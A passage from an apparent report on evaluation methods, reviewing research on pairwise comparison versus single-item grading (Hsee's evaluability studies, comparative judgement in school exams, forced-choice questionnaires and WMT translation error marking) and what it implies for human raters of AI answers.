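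This favours comparison for ranking, at least when the difference is visible on the surface. But one image in each pair was always the intact original, so the study did not test pairs in which both were damaged. Observers also judged which image looked better, and a slightly crisper image does not necessarily change a diagnosis. In a pair of AI answers, the small differences that stand out side by side include distractor features such as layout and tone. A wrong step in a calculation may look as polished as a right one.

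### A torn cover and a missing half

Raters who notice a difference still have to decide how much it matters. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one.

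The $4 gap between the separate groups was statistically weak, but the reversal as a whole was very unlikely to be due to chance. All the students named a price for each dictionary they saw, so seeing the second dictionary was enough to cause the reversal, without any switch between scoring and choosing. Most studies of the two formats cannot establish this.

Hsee explains the result by differences in evaluability, meaning how easily someone can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad without anything to compare it with. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw one dictionary therefore largely ignored the number of entries, while those who saw both could see that 10,000 was small compared with 20,000.

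*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives average prices for two further experiments by Hsee. In one, students offered salaries to programmers who differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in a language called KY. In the other, they priced CD changers that differed in capacity and in distortion, a technical measure of sound quality where lower is better.

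| Item | Price when seen with the other | Price when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 KY programs and a grade average of 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 KY programs and a grade average of 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD changer with 0.003% distortion, holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer with 0.01% distortion, holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| First CD changer, when buyers know the usual range of distortion | $222 | $222 |
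| Second CD changer, when buyers know the usual range of distortion | $186 | $177 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the explanation. When Hsee told students that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst), those who saw only one CD changer could judge its sound quality, and the reversal disappeared.

These results go against the hypothesis that comparisons favor answers with hidden flaws. People gave more weight to the torn cover, which anyone can judge, when they saw one dictionary, and more weight to the thin contents when they saw both. By analogy, a missing colon would lower a program's grade most when the program is graded alone.

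However, the students were shown how many entries each dictionary had and lacked only a sense of whether that number was good. A rater who overlooks the dropped number in program B has the opposite problem, because they would know that a wrong average is bad but don't know that this one is wrong. Evaluability concerns how raters weigh facts they already have, so it doesn't apply to an error they haven't noticed.

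The analogy works better for weaknesses that are visible but hard to judge. A list of four drug side effects may look complete until the rater sees an answer that lists nine. The same applies to the speed of a program or the number of studies in a literature review. Even in these cases, the comparison shows only which answer is more complete.

Absolute grading can get much of the same benefit from reference information. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing else about the exam rated a score of 1,100 at 5.1 on average and a score of 1,400 at 5.8. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Another group knew only that the average score was 1,250. They rated 1,100 and 1,200 about the same, and 1,300 and 1,400 about the same, in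 effect sorting applicants into a fail group and a pass group. Examples of very good and very bad answers might therefore help a grader tell answers apart better than a single standard of acceptability would. Experienced graders may already remember such examples. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge items one at a time often remember earlier ones, so joint and separate evaluation are the ends of a continuum.

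### Extra content with some broken pieces

Another of Hsee's experiments is closer to the case of a long answer with a few errors. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge one or both of two dinnerware sets. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Among people who saw only one set, those who saw the smaller set judged it more favourably than those who saw the larger set judged theirs. People who saw both preferred the larger set.

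Side-by-side viewing arguably produced the more sensible judgment here, since a buyer can throw the broken plates away. A reader can discard the false sentences in an AI answer only if they know which ones are false. If raters treat a long answer with several errors like the larger dinner set, they will prefer it to a shorter answer without errors, and the comparison will have reduced the penalty even for errors they noticed. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which voters showed a similar tolerance. Side by side, they chose a candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would create 1,000 and had a clean record. When they rated the candidates separately, they rated the one with the clean record higher.

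In the dinnerware pattern, the finding that a visible defect weighs heavily on an item seen alone is better supported than the finding that comparison corrects for it. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a conference abstract, reports a replication of three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 people. When each person saw only one option, people again tended to favor the one with less, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original studies. The evidence that people prefer the option with more when they see both was weaker.

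Comparison can also exaggerate a difference. *Misprediction of affective outcomes* revisits an argument by Hsee and Zhang that people who see two options together overestimate how much a difference in quantity will affect their happiness, because they will later experience only one of them. A user likewise normally receives only one answer. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, cautions that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable. For code, at least, a test can settle which program is right, although no test can settle the proper price of a torn dictionary.

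### Flaws that both answers share

Both Python programs divide by zero and stop when asked to average an empty list, even after someone adds the missing colon to A. Research on consumer choice suggests that a rater comparing the programs would give this shared flaw little or no weight. Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, summarise earlier findings that people cancel out features that options share and put more weight on those unique to each.

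Houston, Sherman and Baker reported in 1989 that this process also makes the order of the options matter. People tend to check the second option they read against the first, so the second option's unique features count for more. People therefore lean towards the second option when the two share their bad features but have different good ones, and towards the first when they share their good features but have different bad ones. Two competent answers that each contain a different mistake resemble the latter case, so raters would favour whichever they read first. Running each pair in both orders, as Tripathi and colleagues did with model judges, balances out this effect across raters but doesn't make any single judgment more accurate.

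Hodges's *Reasons for the Referent* reports two studies in which participants rated student election candidates and college courses. Order had a smaller effect on participants who first listed reasons for their feelings about both options. Asking raters to write down the strengths and faults of both answers before voting might also reduce the effect of order, though raters can list only the faults they have found.

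Ignoring a flaw that both answers share does not harm their ranking, which depends only on how they differ, but it does harm the judgment of whether either is acceptable. If both answers recommend the same dangerous dose, the rater's attention moves to whatever sets them apart, which may be the friendlier tone of one of them. This cannot happen to a grader who sees only one answer, because there is no second answer to compare it with.

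This effect may be weaker for technical text. Consumer experiments usually describe a shared feature in the same words for both products, but the same fault can appear in different code. In the two programs, the division by zero comes from `len(numbers)` in A and from `count` in B. A rater who doesn't recognise these as the same fault won't cancel it, but is also unlikely to have noticed it.

Some differences are also easier for people to use than others. In *Comparison and choice*, Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) connect research on how people judge similarity with research on how they decide. A central idea is the alignable difference, in which the options have different values on the same dimension, such as two cars with different fuel consumption. A nonalignable difference is a feature of one option that has no counterpart in the other, such as a sunroof. When Markman and Medin asked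 people to choose between video games based on descriptions and explain their choices, people mentioned more alignable than nonalignable differences.

This should make the dropped number easier to find, since both programs have a step that adds up the list. Translators sometimes spot an error in a similar way, by contrast with a second version. The advantage shrinks if the answers take different approaches and few of their steps correspond. It may also vanish for omissions. If one medical answer warns about a drug interaction and the other never mentions it, that difference is nonalignable, and a rater may give it less weight than it deserves. Differences in length, formatting and confidence are alignable in every pair of texts. The video games were presented as short lists of properties, but a rater of technical answers has to work out which parts correspond before comparing them, which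 takes time and knowledge.

### Choosing the better or rejecting the worse

A developer could ask raters which of two flawed answers to reject instead of which is better. In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that these two kinds of question often give inconsistent results, even though rejecting one of two options amounts to choosing the other. In the best-known of his eight problems, people read about two divorced parents who both wanted custody of their child. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of those asked who should get custody, 64% chose Parent B, as did 55% of those asked who should be denied it. These figures would add up to 100% if the two questions gave matching results, but they add up to 119%.

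Shafir's explanation was compatibility, meaning that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. If this is right, asking raters which answer to reject would direct their attention to errors, and an impressive answer with one serious fault would do worse than if they were asked which answer to choose.

The evidence for this is mixed. Many Labs 2, a large 2018 replication project listed in FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, repeated the custody problem and found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave all eight problems to 1,026 people. Two problems produced the original effect, two produced its opposite and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, Parent B's total was 101.8%.

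Their data fit the accentuation hypothesis better. It holds that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to differences between the options when they choose, which widens the lead of the option that is more attractive overall. With the two programs, asking for the better one would therefore widen the lead of the program that already looks better, which is B if the rater has missed the dropped number.

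Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions were out of date. In new surveys, people rated the supposedly neutral Parent A quite positively, perhaps because average working hours and an average income had become more appealing. In their two updated versions of the custody problem, with 552 and 564 participants, the parent with more strengths and weaknesses got totals of 128% and 119%. Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, maintained that the original materials had given only partial support, with two successes out of eight.

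The updated versions are good evidence that the effect can occur, but they cover only one problem, and the researchers chose its descriptions after measuring how people felt about each item. Nobody can choose the flaws in AI answers so carefully. The custody descriptions also state every weakness openly, so raters only have to decide how much each one matters. In technical text, where errors can be hidden, the instruction to reject would also have to make raters search harder. A developer could test this cheaply by planting known errors in pairs of answers, then asking half the raters which answer is better and the other half which is worse. If the second group marks down the answer with the hidden error more often, the wording helps.

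## Comparative judgement in education and testing

Schools and examination boards have tried pairwise comparison, which educators call comparative judgement, on real work, where most scripts contain mistakes that nobody has pointed out to the judges. Each judge chooses the better of two students' scripts, and the choices of many judges then place every script on a single scale. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing this way since 2017. Researchers can check these scales against marks awarded under a detailed mark scheme, so schools provide some of the best evidence on how the two formats compare.

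### From pairs to a scale

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the first use of the fully developed method, in a trial that Goldsmiths, University of London, conducted. Students at 17 schools spent seven hours on a design task and recorded their work in 357 online portfolios. Twenty-eight judges, most of them teachers from those schools, made about 120 comparisons each. In each comparison, a judge decided which of two portfolios was stronger, without awarding marks.

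The software paired portfolios at random in the first round. In the next three rounds it matched portfolios that had won equally often, as organisers of chess tournaments do. After that, it estimated each portfolio's quality with a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model and used the estimates to choose later pairs. The information from a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first portfolio's probability of winning, so it is greatest when the two portfolios are equally good. The researchers aimed for pairs 0.67 units apart, where the stronger portfolio wins about two times in three and the comparison gives 90% of the maximum information. After 17 rounds they had a complete scale from less than 6% of the possible pairs.

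Alastair Pollitt, the examinations researcher behind the procedure, wanted it to replace marking. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, points out that marking is little more than two centuries old and spread mainly because universities had more graduates to assess. He sees comparison as a return to judging work as a whole. He also argues that examiners using written grade descriptions must imagine a typical performance at each grade, and that they imagine different ones. In a comparison, a judge's strictness affects both scripts and so cancels out. A judge's tendency to overlook a certain kind of error does not cancel out when only one script contains that error, because it favours that script.

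Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, find the psychological case for comparative judgement incomplete. Its advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that these judgments are "little better than ordinal" and spent much of the same book on how they go wrong. Thurstone worked with short statements and handwriting samples, which people can take in almost at once. A judge comparing two long essays has to remember one while reading the other, and may fall back on the kind of internal standard that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

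### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Researchers usually report a figure called scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between scripts rather than noise:

reliability = 1 − (typical error of an estimate / standard deviation of the estimates)²

In the Goldsmiths trial, the standard deviation was 4.45 times the typical error, which gives a reliability of 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

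These figures are surprisingly high, given that the Goldsmiths judges made only about 19 comparisons per portfolio. In 2019 Verhavert and colleagues combined the results of 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) describes 0.90 as a common target for high-stakes assessment.

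Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, suspected that the adaptive choice of pairs was responsible. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. If judges decided by coin toss, about one script in sixteen would win all of its first four comparisons. The software would then match it with other winning scripts and rarely with losing ones, which would beat it half the time and show that its wins were due to chance. The effect of early luck therefore stays in the estimates and spreads them out, which makes the scale look more reliable.

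Bramley and Vitello later tested this on 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam students in England take at 16. One group of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive scale had an apparent reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after a correction based on a subset of essays that were all compared with one another. The random scale had a reliability of 0.72, but it correlated slightly better with outside measures of the students' performance.

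A more direct check is to have two separate groups judge the same work and correlate their scales. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list a version of this, split-halves reliability, as the other widely used estimate. When the developers of the Goldsmiths software had two groups judge essays for the International Baccalaureate, the usual formula gave a reliability of 0.95, but the two groups' rankings correlated at only 0.64.

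The developers accepted the problem. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, whose work Kimbell recounts, simulated 100 items under different pairing rules. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and with inconsistent judges. They recommended pairing scripts at least 1.5 units apart, where the better one wins about 82% of the time, and ignoring the reliability figure until round 15. Bramley told Kimbell that these settings were sensible, but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairs also give a trustworthy figure, only more slowly. The same question applies to Arena and other rankings of AI models that choose pairs adaptively, and a second panel would help check their results too.

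### How well comparisons agree with marks

Jones and Inglis, in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, tested both formats on 750 students aged 14 or 15. Four experienced question writers designed an 11-page mathematics paper without having to plan how it would be marked. Three teachers with at least ten years' experience marked the scripts using a 16-page mark scheme. Fifteen judges, from first-year PhD students to experienced teachers, made 3,607 comparisons, or about ten per script. They worked through the paper beforehand but never saw the mark scheme. A fourth marker and five further judges repeated the exercise on about 250 scripts.

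| Correlation | Marking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Between the first and second groups of assessors | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| With predicted GCSE grades, all scripts | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| With predicted GCSE grades, second group | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Across all 750 scripts, the comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the marks, as high as the correlation between the two groups of judges. Less experienced people without a mark scheme therefore ranked the scripts about as well as careful markers did, though not better.

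The judges worked very quickly. Jones and Inglis paid them on the assumption that they would make 50 comparisons an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for 22 pages. During training, the researchers suggested shortcuts such as concentrating on certain questions or checking how many the student had attempted. Nobody can check every line of working at that speed. Reading only part of each script can still produce a good ranking because students who make mistakes on some questions tend to make them on others. It works much less well for an AI answer that is sound except for one wrong dose.

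*Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (Steedle and Ferrara, 2016) analysed responses to two essay prompts and found that comparisons agreed with rubric scores about as closely as two professional scorers would be expected to agree with each other. The comparisons also correlated slightly better with a multiple-choice writing test. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, and a rubric score took 119. However, a reliability above 0.80 required about nine comparisons per essay. Even if each comparison counts towards both essays, that is about seven minutes of judging per essay, compared with two minutes for a single rubric score.

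This difference in effort matters when researchers credit comparison with greater accuracy. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, Benton and Gallacher used Bramley and Vitello's 150 essays, which several examiners had also marked, to test how well each method predicted the same students' results on other assessments. Marks became better predictors when several examiners marked each essay and a statistical model adjusted the results. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the number of judgments and the model could explain any advantage of comparison, even if seeing two essays at once had no benefit of its own. A fair test of the two formats on AI answers should give each the same number of raters or the same amount of time.

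Comparative judgement does not always agree well with marks. In *Five go marking an exam question*, twelve judges compared 64 university scripts that staff had already marked. The judges were consistent with each other, but their agreement with the marks was disappointing. Hurried marking during term may be partly to blame, but the worst discrepancies seemed to arise because the judges had inadequate criteria.

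### What judges notice

A high overall correlation can coexist with a consistent bias towards some kinds of flaw. Chambers and Cunningham looked for such biases in a GCSE physical education paper marked out of 60. For each of four features, they chose ten scripts, which volunteers copied by hand to make pairs of versions that differed only in that feature. Ten experienced examiners then ranked packs of four scripts from best to worst, seeing only one version of each altered script. None of the changes should have raised a script's mark, and most left it the same.

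| Change to the script | Average effect, in marks | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied crossings-out and insertions | +0.95 | 0.776 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.25 | 0.444 |
| Made handwriting easier to read | +4.65 | 0.054 |
| Replaced wrong answers worth zero with blanks | −5.20 | 0.026 |

Spelling and neatness had no clear effect, but blanks lowered a script's mark by about five more than wrong answers that also earned no marks. An examiner sees a blank immediately but has to read and check a wrong answer to find the fault, so the result fits the hypothesis that comparisons favor work whose faults are harder to see. Judges might instead have given students credit for trying. At least one judge did look beyond completeness, remarking of a script with no blanks that "the quality isn't there".

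With only ten scripts per feature and four tests, a single result at this level could be due to chance. However, Bramley found an effect in the same direction with chemistry scripts in 2009, where blanks lowered the result by about two marks, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chambers and Cunningham also cite English language trials in which judges may have used blanks as a quick way to separate scripts. A marker who follows the mark scheme gives zero for either a blank or a wrong answer, so a rubric prevents this bias.

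Judges in Bramley's experiment also ranked scripts higher when more of the marks came from questions that tested "good chemistry", which suggests that they paid attention to the substance of the answers. Neither experiment varied length on its own, although replacing answers with blanks also makes a script shorter.

Jones and Inglis asked their judges to rate what had influenced them from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), and thirteen replied. Errors averaged −0.92 and untidy presentation −0.46, while six good qualities averaged between 1.00 and 1.31. Formal notation and mathematical vocabulary counted no more than originality or a well-structured layout. By their own account, the judges gave slightly more weight to strengths than to errors. However, they could report only the influence of errors they had noticed, and none of these studies involved planting mathematical or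 factual mistakes and counting how many the judges caught.

*Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Online workers assessed students' short answers, and their verdicts matched the researchers' 73% of the time when they put answers into categories and 86% when they compared them. A worker who overrates two answers equally will put both in the wrong category but can still pick the better one, so the workers may not have found more faults when comparing.

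Experts sometimes judge more consistently than non-experts. When Davies, Alcock and Jones asked mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians to compare written explanations of mathematical proof, the non-mathematicians failed to produce a reliable scale. But consistent judgments don't guarantee expertise. Kelly and colleagues cite a study by McMahon and Jones in which students and teachers compared reports of a chemistry experiment. The students valued factual recall and the teachers valued scientific explanation, yet both groups had high reliability (0.893 and 0.874). Raters who all miss the same error will also judge consistently.

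### Mark schemes and halo effects

With a mark scheme, a student can see where the marks went and challenge them, a teacher can see what to work on, and a marker knows what to check. Comparative judgement provides only a position on a scale. Pollitt answers that the software keeps a record of every comparison and that an examination board can order more if a student appeals. Kelly and colleagues reply that further comparisons don't show that the judges used appropriate criteria. They doubt that an appeal to expert consensus would satisfy a school-leaver who has lost a university place.

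Mark schemes can fail to reward good work. Teachers in the Goldsmiths trial complained that some excellent projects did not match an examination board's criteria. Adding criteria can make accurate reporting harder. According to Kimbell, England's National Curriculum once had so many statements of attainment that examination groups said they could not report on them all with reasonable accuracy.

Mark schemes also affect the questions. Jones and Inglis argue that the demand for consistent marking pushes examiners towards short questions with predictable answers. They had question writers produce a paper without that demand, and 94 teachers rated it better than a typical GCSE paper at assessing problem solving (0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) but worse at assessing mathematical content (−1.10).

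Markers who score each criterion separately may still not judge each one independently. In a halo effect, a marker's overall impression, or one striking quality, influences the marks on everything else. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Crisp in which examiners thought aloud as they marked geography papers. Some reconsidered individual marks because the total did not match the level they felt the student had reached. In the same way, a fluent answer could gain marks for accuracy without anyone checking its facts.

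One of Chambers and Cunningham's examiners said that neat handwriting can prejudice a marker who reads a whole paper, but that the effect is less obvious when the marker grades everyone's first question and then everyone's second. AI developers could similarly have one rater check only the facts and another judge only the style. Comparing whole scripts offers no such protection, because judges are asked only for an overall impression. An editorial in Research Matters, Cambridge's assessment journal, likens these quick judgments to first impressions of people, which stereotypes can distort.

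### Setting a pass mark

A comparative scale has no natural zero, so it has no natural pass mark. The Goldsmiths researchers therefore assigned grades through a separate process. Experts can do this by reading scripts at several points on the scale and deciding where acceptable work begins. This is absolute grading, but only scripts near the boundary need it.

Another way is to mix in anchor scripts, which examiners have already graded. Suppose borderline passes from last year average 0.4 on the combined scale. New scripts above 0.4 then pass, and if even the best new script is at 0.1, they all fail. Anchors therefore let examiners use comparisons to fail an entire batch.

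Examination boards can use comparative judgement to set a pass mark equivalent to the previous year's. In Chambers and Cunningham's study, one unit on the scale of judged quality corresponded to about five marks. Suppose last year's pass mark was 30 and scripts with 30 marks were at 0.4 on the scale. If this year's scripts with 30 marks are at 1.0, students had to do better work to earn the same mark, so this year's paper was harder. The difference of 0.6 units corresponds to three marks, so the new pass mark is 27.

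Judges must allow for question difficulty when they compare scripts, and the editorial in Research Matters expresses doubt that they can. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods*, by researchers at England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, notes that such methods give consistent results but that few studies have checked them against robust statistical methods. Anchors also cannot reveal hidden errors, so a new script with a serious mistake that judges miss may beat a sound borderline anchor and pass. The boundary also depends on the earlier judgment that the anchor was good enough.

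Raters can also score each text separately against a fixed set of examples. Bouwer and colleagues, in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, found that these benchmark ratings were highly consistent with comparative judgement but clustered in the middle of the scale. For AI answers, the examples could include one that reads well but contains a serious error, to remind raters that polish is not enough for a pass.

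### Forced-choice questionnaires

Psychologists also lack a zero point when they have people compare statements about themselves. On an ordinary questionnaire, some people agree with nearly everything, others avoid the ends of the scale, and job applicants may exaggerate their virtues. On a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents might instead read three statements and choose the ones most and least like them. Nobody can agree with all three, and if the statements are equally flattering, applicants can't easily tell which choice will impress an employer.

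Suppose a questionnaire has ten such sets, each with one statement about being organised, one about being sociable and one about being calm. The first choice in each set earns two points, the second earns one and the last earns none, so everyone's total is 30. Someone who is exceptionally organised, sociable and calm may score 10 on each trait, and so may someone who is none of these things. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a person's traits with each other. They can show that an applicant is more organised than sociable, but not that one applicant is more organised than another.

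The fixed total also distorts the relationships between traits, because a point given to one trait can't go to another. If scores on *k* traits have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.5 for three traits, even if the traits themselves are positively correlated.

In 2011 Brown and Maydeu-Olivares proposed a repair, the Thurstonian item response model, which applies Thurstone's law to how well each statement seems to fit the respondent. If statement 1 measures trait *a* and statement 2 measures trait *b*, then:

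P(choose 1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁η*ₐ* − λ₂η*ᵦ*) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²))

Here ηₐ and ηᵦ are the person's levels on the two traits, and μ is a statement's general popularity. λ is how strongly the statement reflects its trait, and ψ² is the variance of the random fluctuation in how well the statement seems to fit the person. A ranking of three statements counts as three comparisons. The analyst estimates these quantities from many respondents, usually setting each trait's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1.

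The model can recover a person's trait levels if some pairs contain two strengths and others contain a strength and a weakness. When both statements describe strengths and have the same λ, the choice depends only on the difference between the two traits, so someone with levels of 2 and 1 answers like someone with levels of −1 and −2. If the second statement describes a weakness, such as "I lose my temper easily", its λ is negative and the choice depends on the sum of the traits. The sums are 3 and −3, so these two people answer differently. The difference and the sum together determine each level.

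Pairing a strength with a weakness makes the flattering choice obvious, which brings back the faking that the format was meant to reduce. If test designers use only strengths and measure only a few traits, the estimates can remain partly relative. The model also assumes that a statement works the same way regardless of which statements appear beside it. Even without these problems, zero represents the average respondent, so an employer who needs a minimum standard has to set one separately.

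## Translators marking errors singly and side by side

None of the school studies counted how many mistakes judges caught in each format. Translation researchers have such counts because they often ask professional translators to mark every error they find in a text. Most of this work is connected with the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where developers' systems translate the same texts and human raters judge the results. Its organisers have switched between scoring and comparing several times, and in 2026 they combined the two.

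### How WMT changed its method

In 2006, WMT's participants scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original's meaning survived). To get raters to agree more often, the organisers then had them rank several translations of the same sentence, often five at a time. Ranking was the official method from 2008 to 2016. Meanwhile, experiments suggested that raters were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one. In 2017 WMT adopted direct assessment as its official method, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that direct assessment is reliable when each item receives 15 or more judgments.

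Direct assessment lost credibility when good human translations scored below machine output. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in texts from WMT's 2020 round. For Chinese–English, crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of the nine they scored. The professionals gave it an average of 3.62 penalty points per segment (a passage of one or more sentences), which placed it second of ten, behind another human translation. The best machine translation averaged 5.03.

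Much of this reversal came from the choice of raters. When a separate group of professionals scored each segment from 0 to 6, they also ranked both human translations first. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the disputed translation seventh. WMT's crowd workers had also judged each translation against an English reference translation instead of the Chinese original. Better-qualified raters could also get the ranking wrong. For English–German, WMT's raters were researchers and translators, and they ranked last a human translation that the professionals later ranked third.

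Freitag and colleagues used an error-marking method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The translator highlights up to five errors in a segment and gives each one a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, style or terminology. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to mark. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable.

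Song and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a Chinese news report about tourism in Singapore. One translation calls the coronavirus epidemic the "new crown epidemic", a major accuracy error, and also contains a minor grammatical error, for a total of 6 points. The other contains three minor errors, for a total of 3. The second translation gets the better score despite having more errors, because the points reflect severity.

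WMT began using MQM in 2021, but it is slow and complicated, with 36 subcategories of error in its core version. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler version in which raters highlight errors as major or minor, without categories, and then give the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) cite median times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, and doubt that either is long enough to find subtle errors. In WMT's 2024 English–Russian evaluation, ESA raters marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment. In-house raters using ESA on the same material marked 3.34, but took more than four times as long. The researchers attribute the difference to the choice of raters, but the in-house raters also saw eight translations of each segment together, which may have helped.

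According to the task description from WMT (2026), the organisers chose contrastive ESA for the latest round, which took place in Budapest in October 2026. A rater sees several translations of the same document side by side, as in the ranking years, but marks the errors in each and gives each its own score instead of having to pick a winner. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' report under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

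### The same translations judged in three ways

To separate the effects of what raters see and what they have to decide, Song and colleagues had the same professional translators judge the same texts in three ways:

- In single marking, they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors with MQM.
- In side-by-side marking, they saw two translations and marked the errors in both.
- In plain preference, they saw two translations and chose one as better or much better, or called them about the same, without marking errors.

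Comparing the results of single and side-by-side marking shows the effect of seeing a second translation. Comparing side-by-side marking with plain preference shows the effect of removing the error-marking step.

The texts were news articles, with 377 segments for Chinese–English and 104 for English–German. For each language pair, the researchers formed five pairs of systems of similar quality. Three translators judged each translation in all three formats, and every translator could read the original text.

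| Measure | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Plain preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Consistency on shared errors, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency on shared errors, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
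| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Krippendorff's α measures how much translators agreed on which translation was better, or that neither was. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. All six figures are low, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among experts. When the Chinese–English translations being compared shared little wording, agreement was almost identical in all three formats.

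Working side by side improved consistency much more. If two translations contain the same faulty phrase, a consistent translator marks it in both. Translators who saw one translation at a time often marked such an error in one version but not in the other. Those who saw both together and had to mark every error usually marked it in both, whereas consumers comparing two products tend to ignore the features they share. The measure counts only errors that a translator marked in at least one version, so it doesn't show how many shared errors translators missed in both.

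Inconsistent marking also explains why single marking produced so few ties. A translator who marks a shared error in only one version creates an unjustified difference in score.

The choice of format made little difference to how systems ranked. All three formats gave the same order for all five Chinese–English pairs and for four of the five English–German pairs. Plain preference reversed the order in the remaining pair, but the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who only wants to know which system is better could therefore use plain preference and finish in less than half the time.

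### Fewer errors, but more serious ones

Song and colleagues also counted the errors that translators marked in each format. The totals below sum their figures across all error categories.

| Errors marked | Chinese–English, single | Chinese–English, side by side | English–German, single | English–German, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 13,275 | 9,779 | 9,977 | 9,457 |
| All minor errors | 10,545 | 6,277 | 7,459 | 7,113 |
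| Minor accuracy errors | 1,588 | 1,198 | 1,594 | 1,568 |
| Major accuracy errors | 2,120 | 3,027 | 1,652 | 1,695 |

In Chinese–English, translators marked 26% fewer errors side by side than singly, but 43% more major accuracy errors. In English–German, they marked only 3% more major accuracy errors. The Chinese–English counts leave out segments handled by one translator who marked far more errors than the others. With those segments included, the Chinese–English total fell by only about 10%.

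Song and colleagues suggest that seeing two translations exposes accuracy errors, especially when only one of them contains the error. Someone reading a single translation may accept a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning, but someone reading two sees that they disagree and checks the original. Comparing the two Python programs might expose the dropped number in the same way. The researchers think the effect was larger for Chinese–English because the languages are so different that accuracy is the main difficulty. English and German are closely related, so fluency matters more.

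Their evidence includes a review of 50 segments from one Chinese–English system, in which they found many accuracy errors that translators had marked side by side but not singly. But they picked the system with the largest increase in accuracy errors, and they don't report how many errors translators marked singly but missed side by side.

### Did comparison expose the errors?

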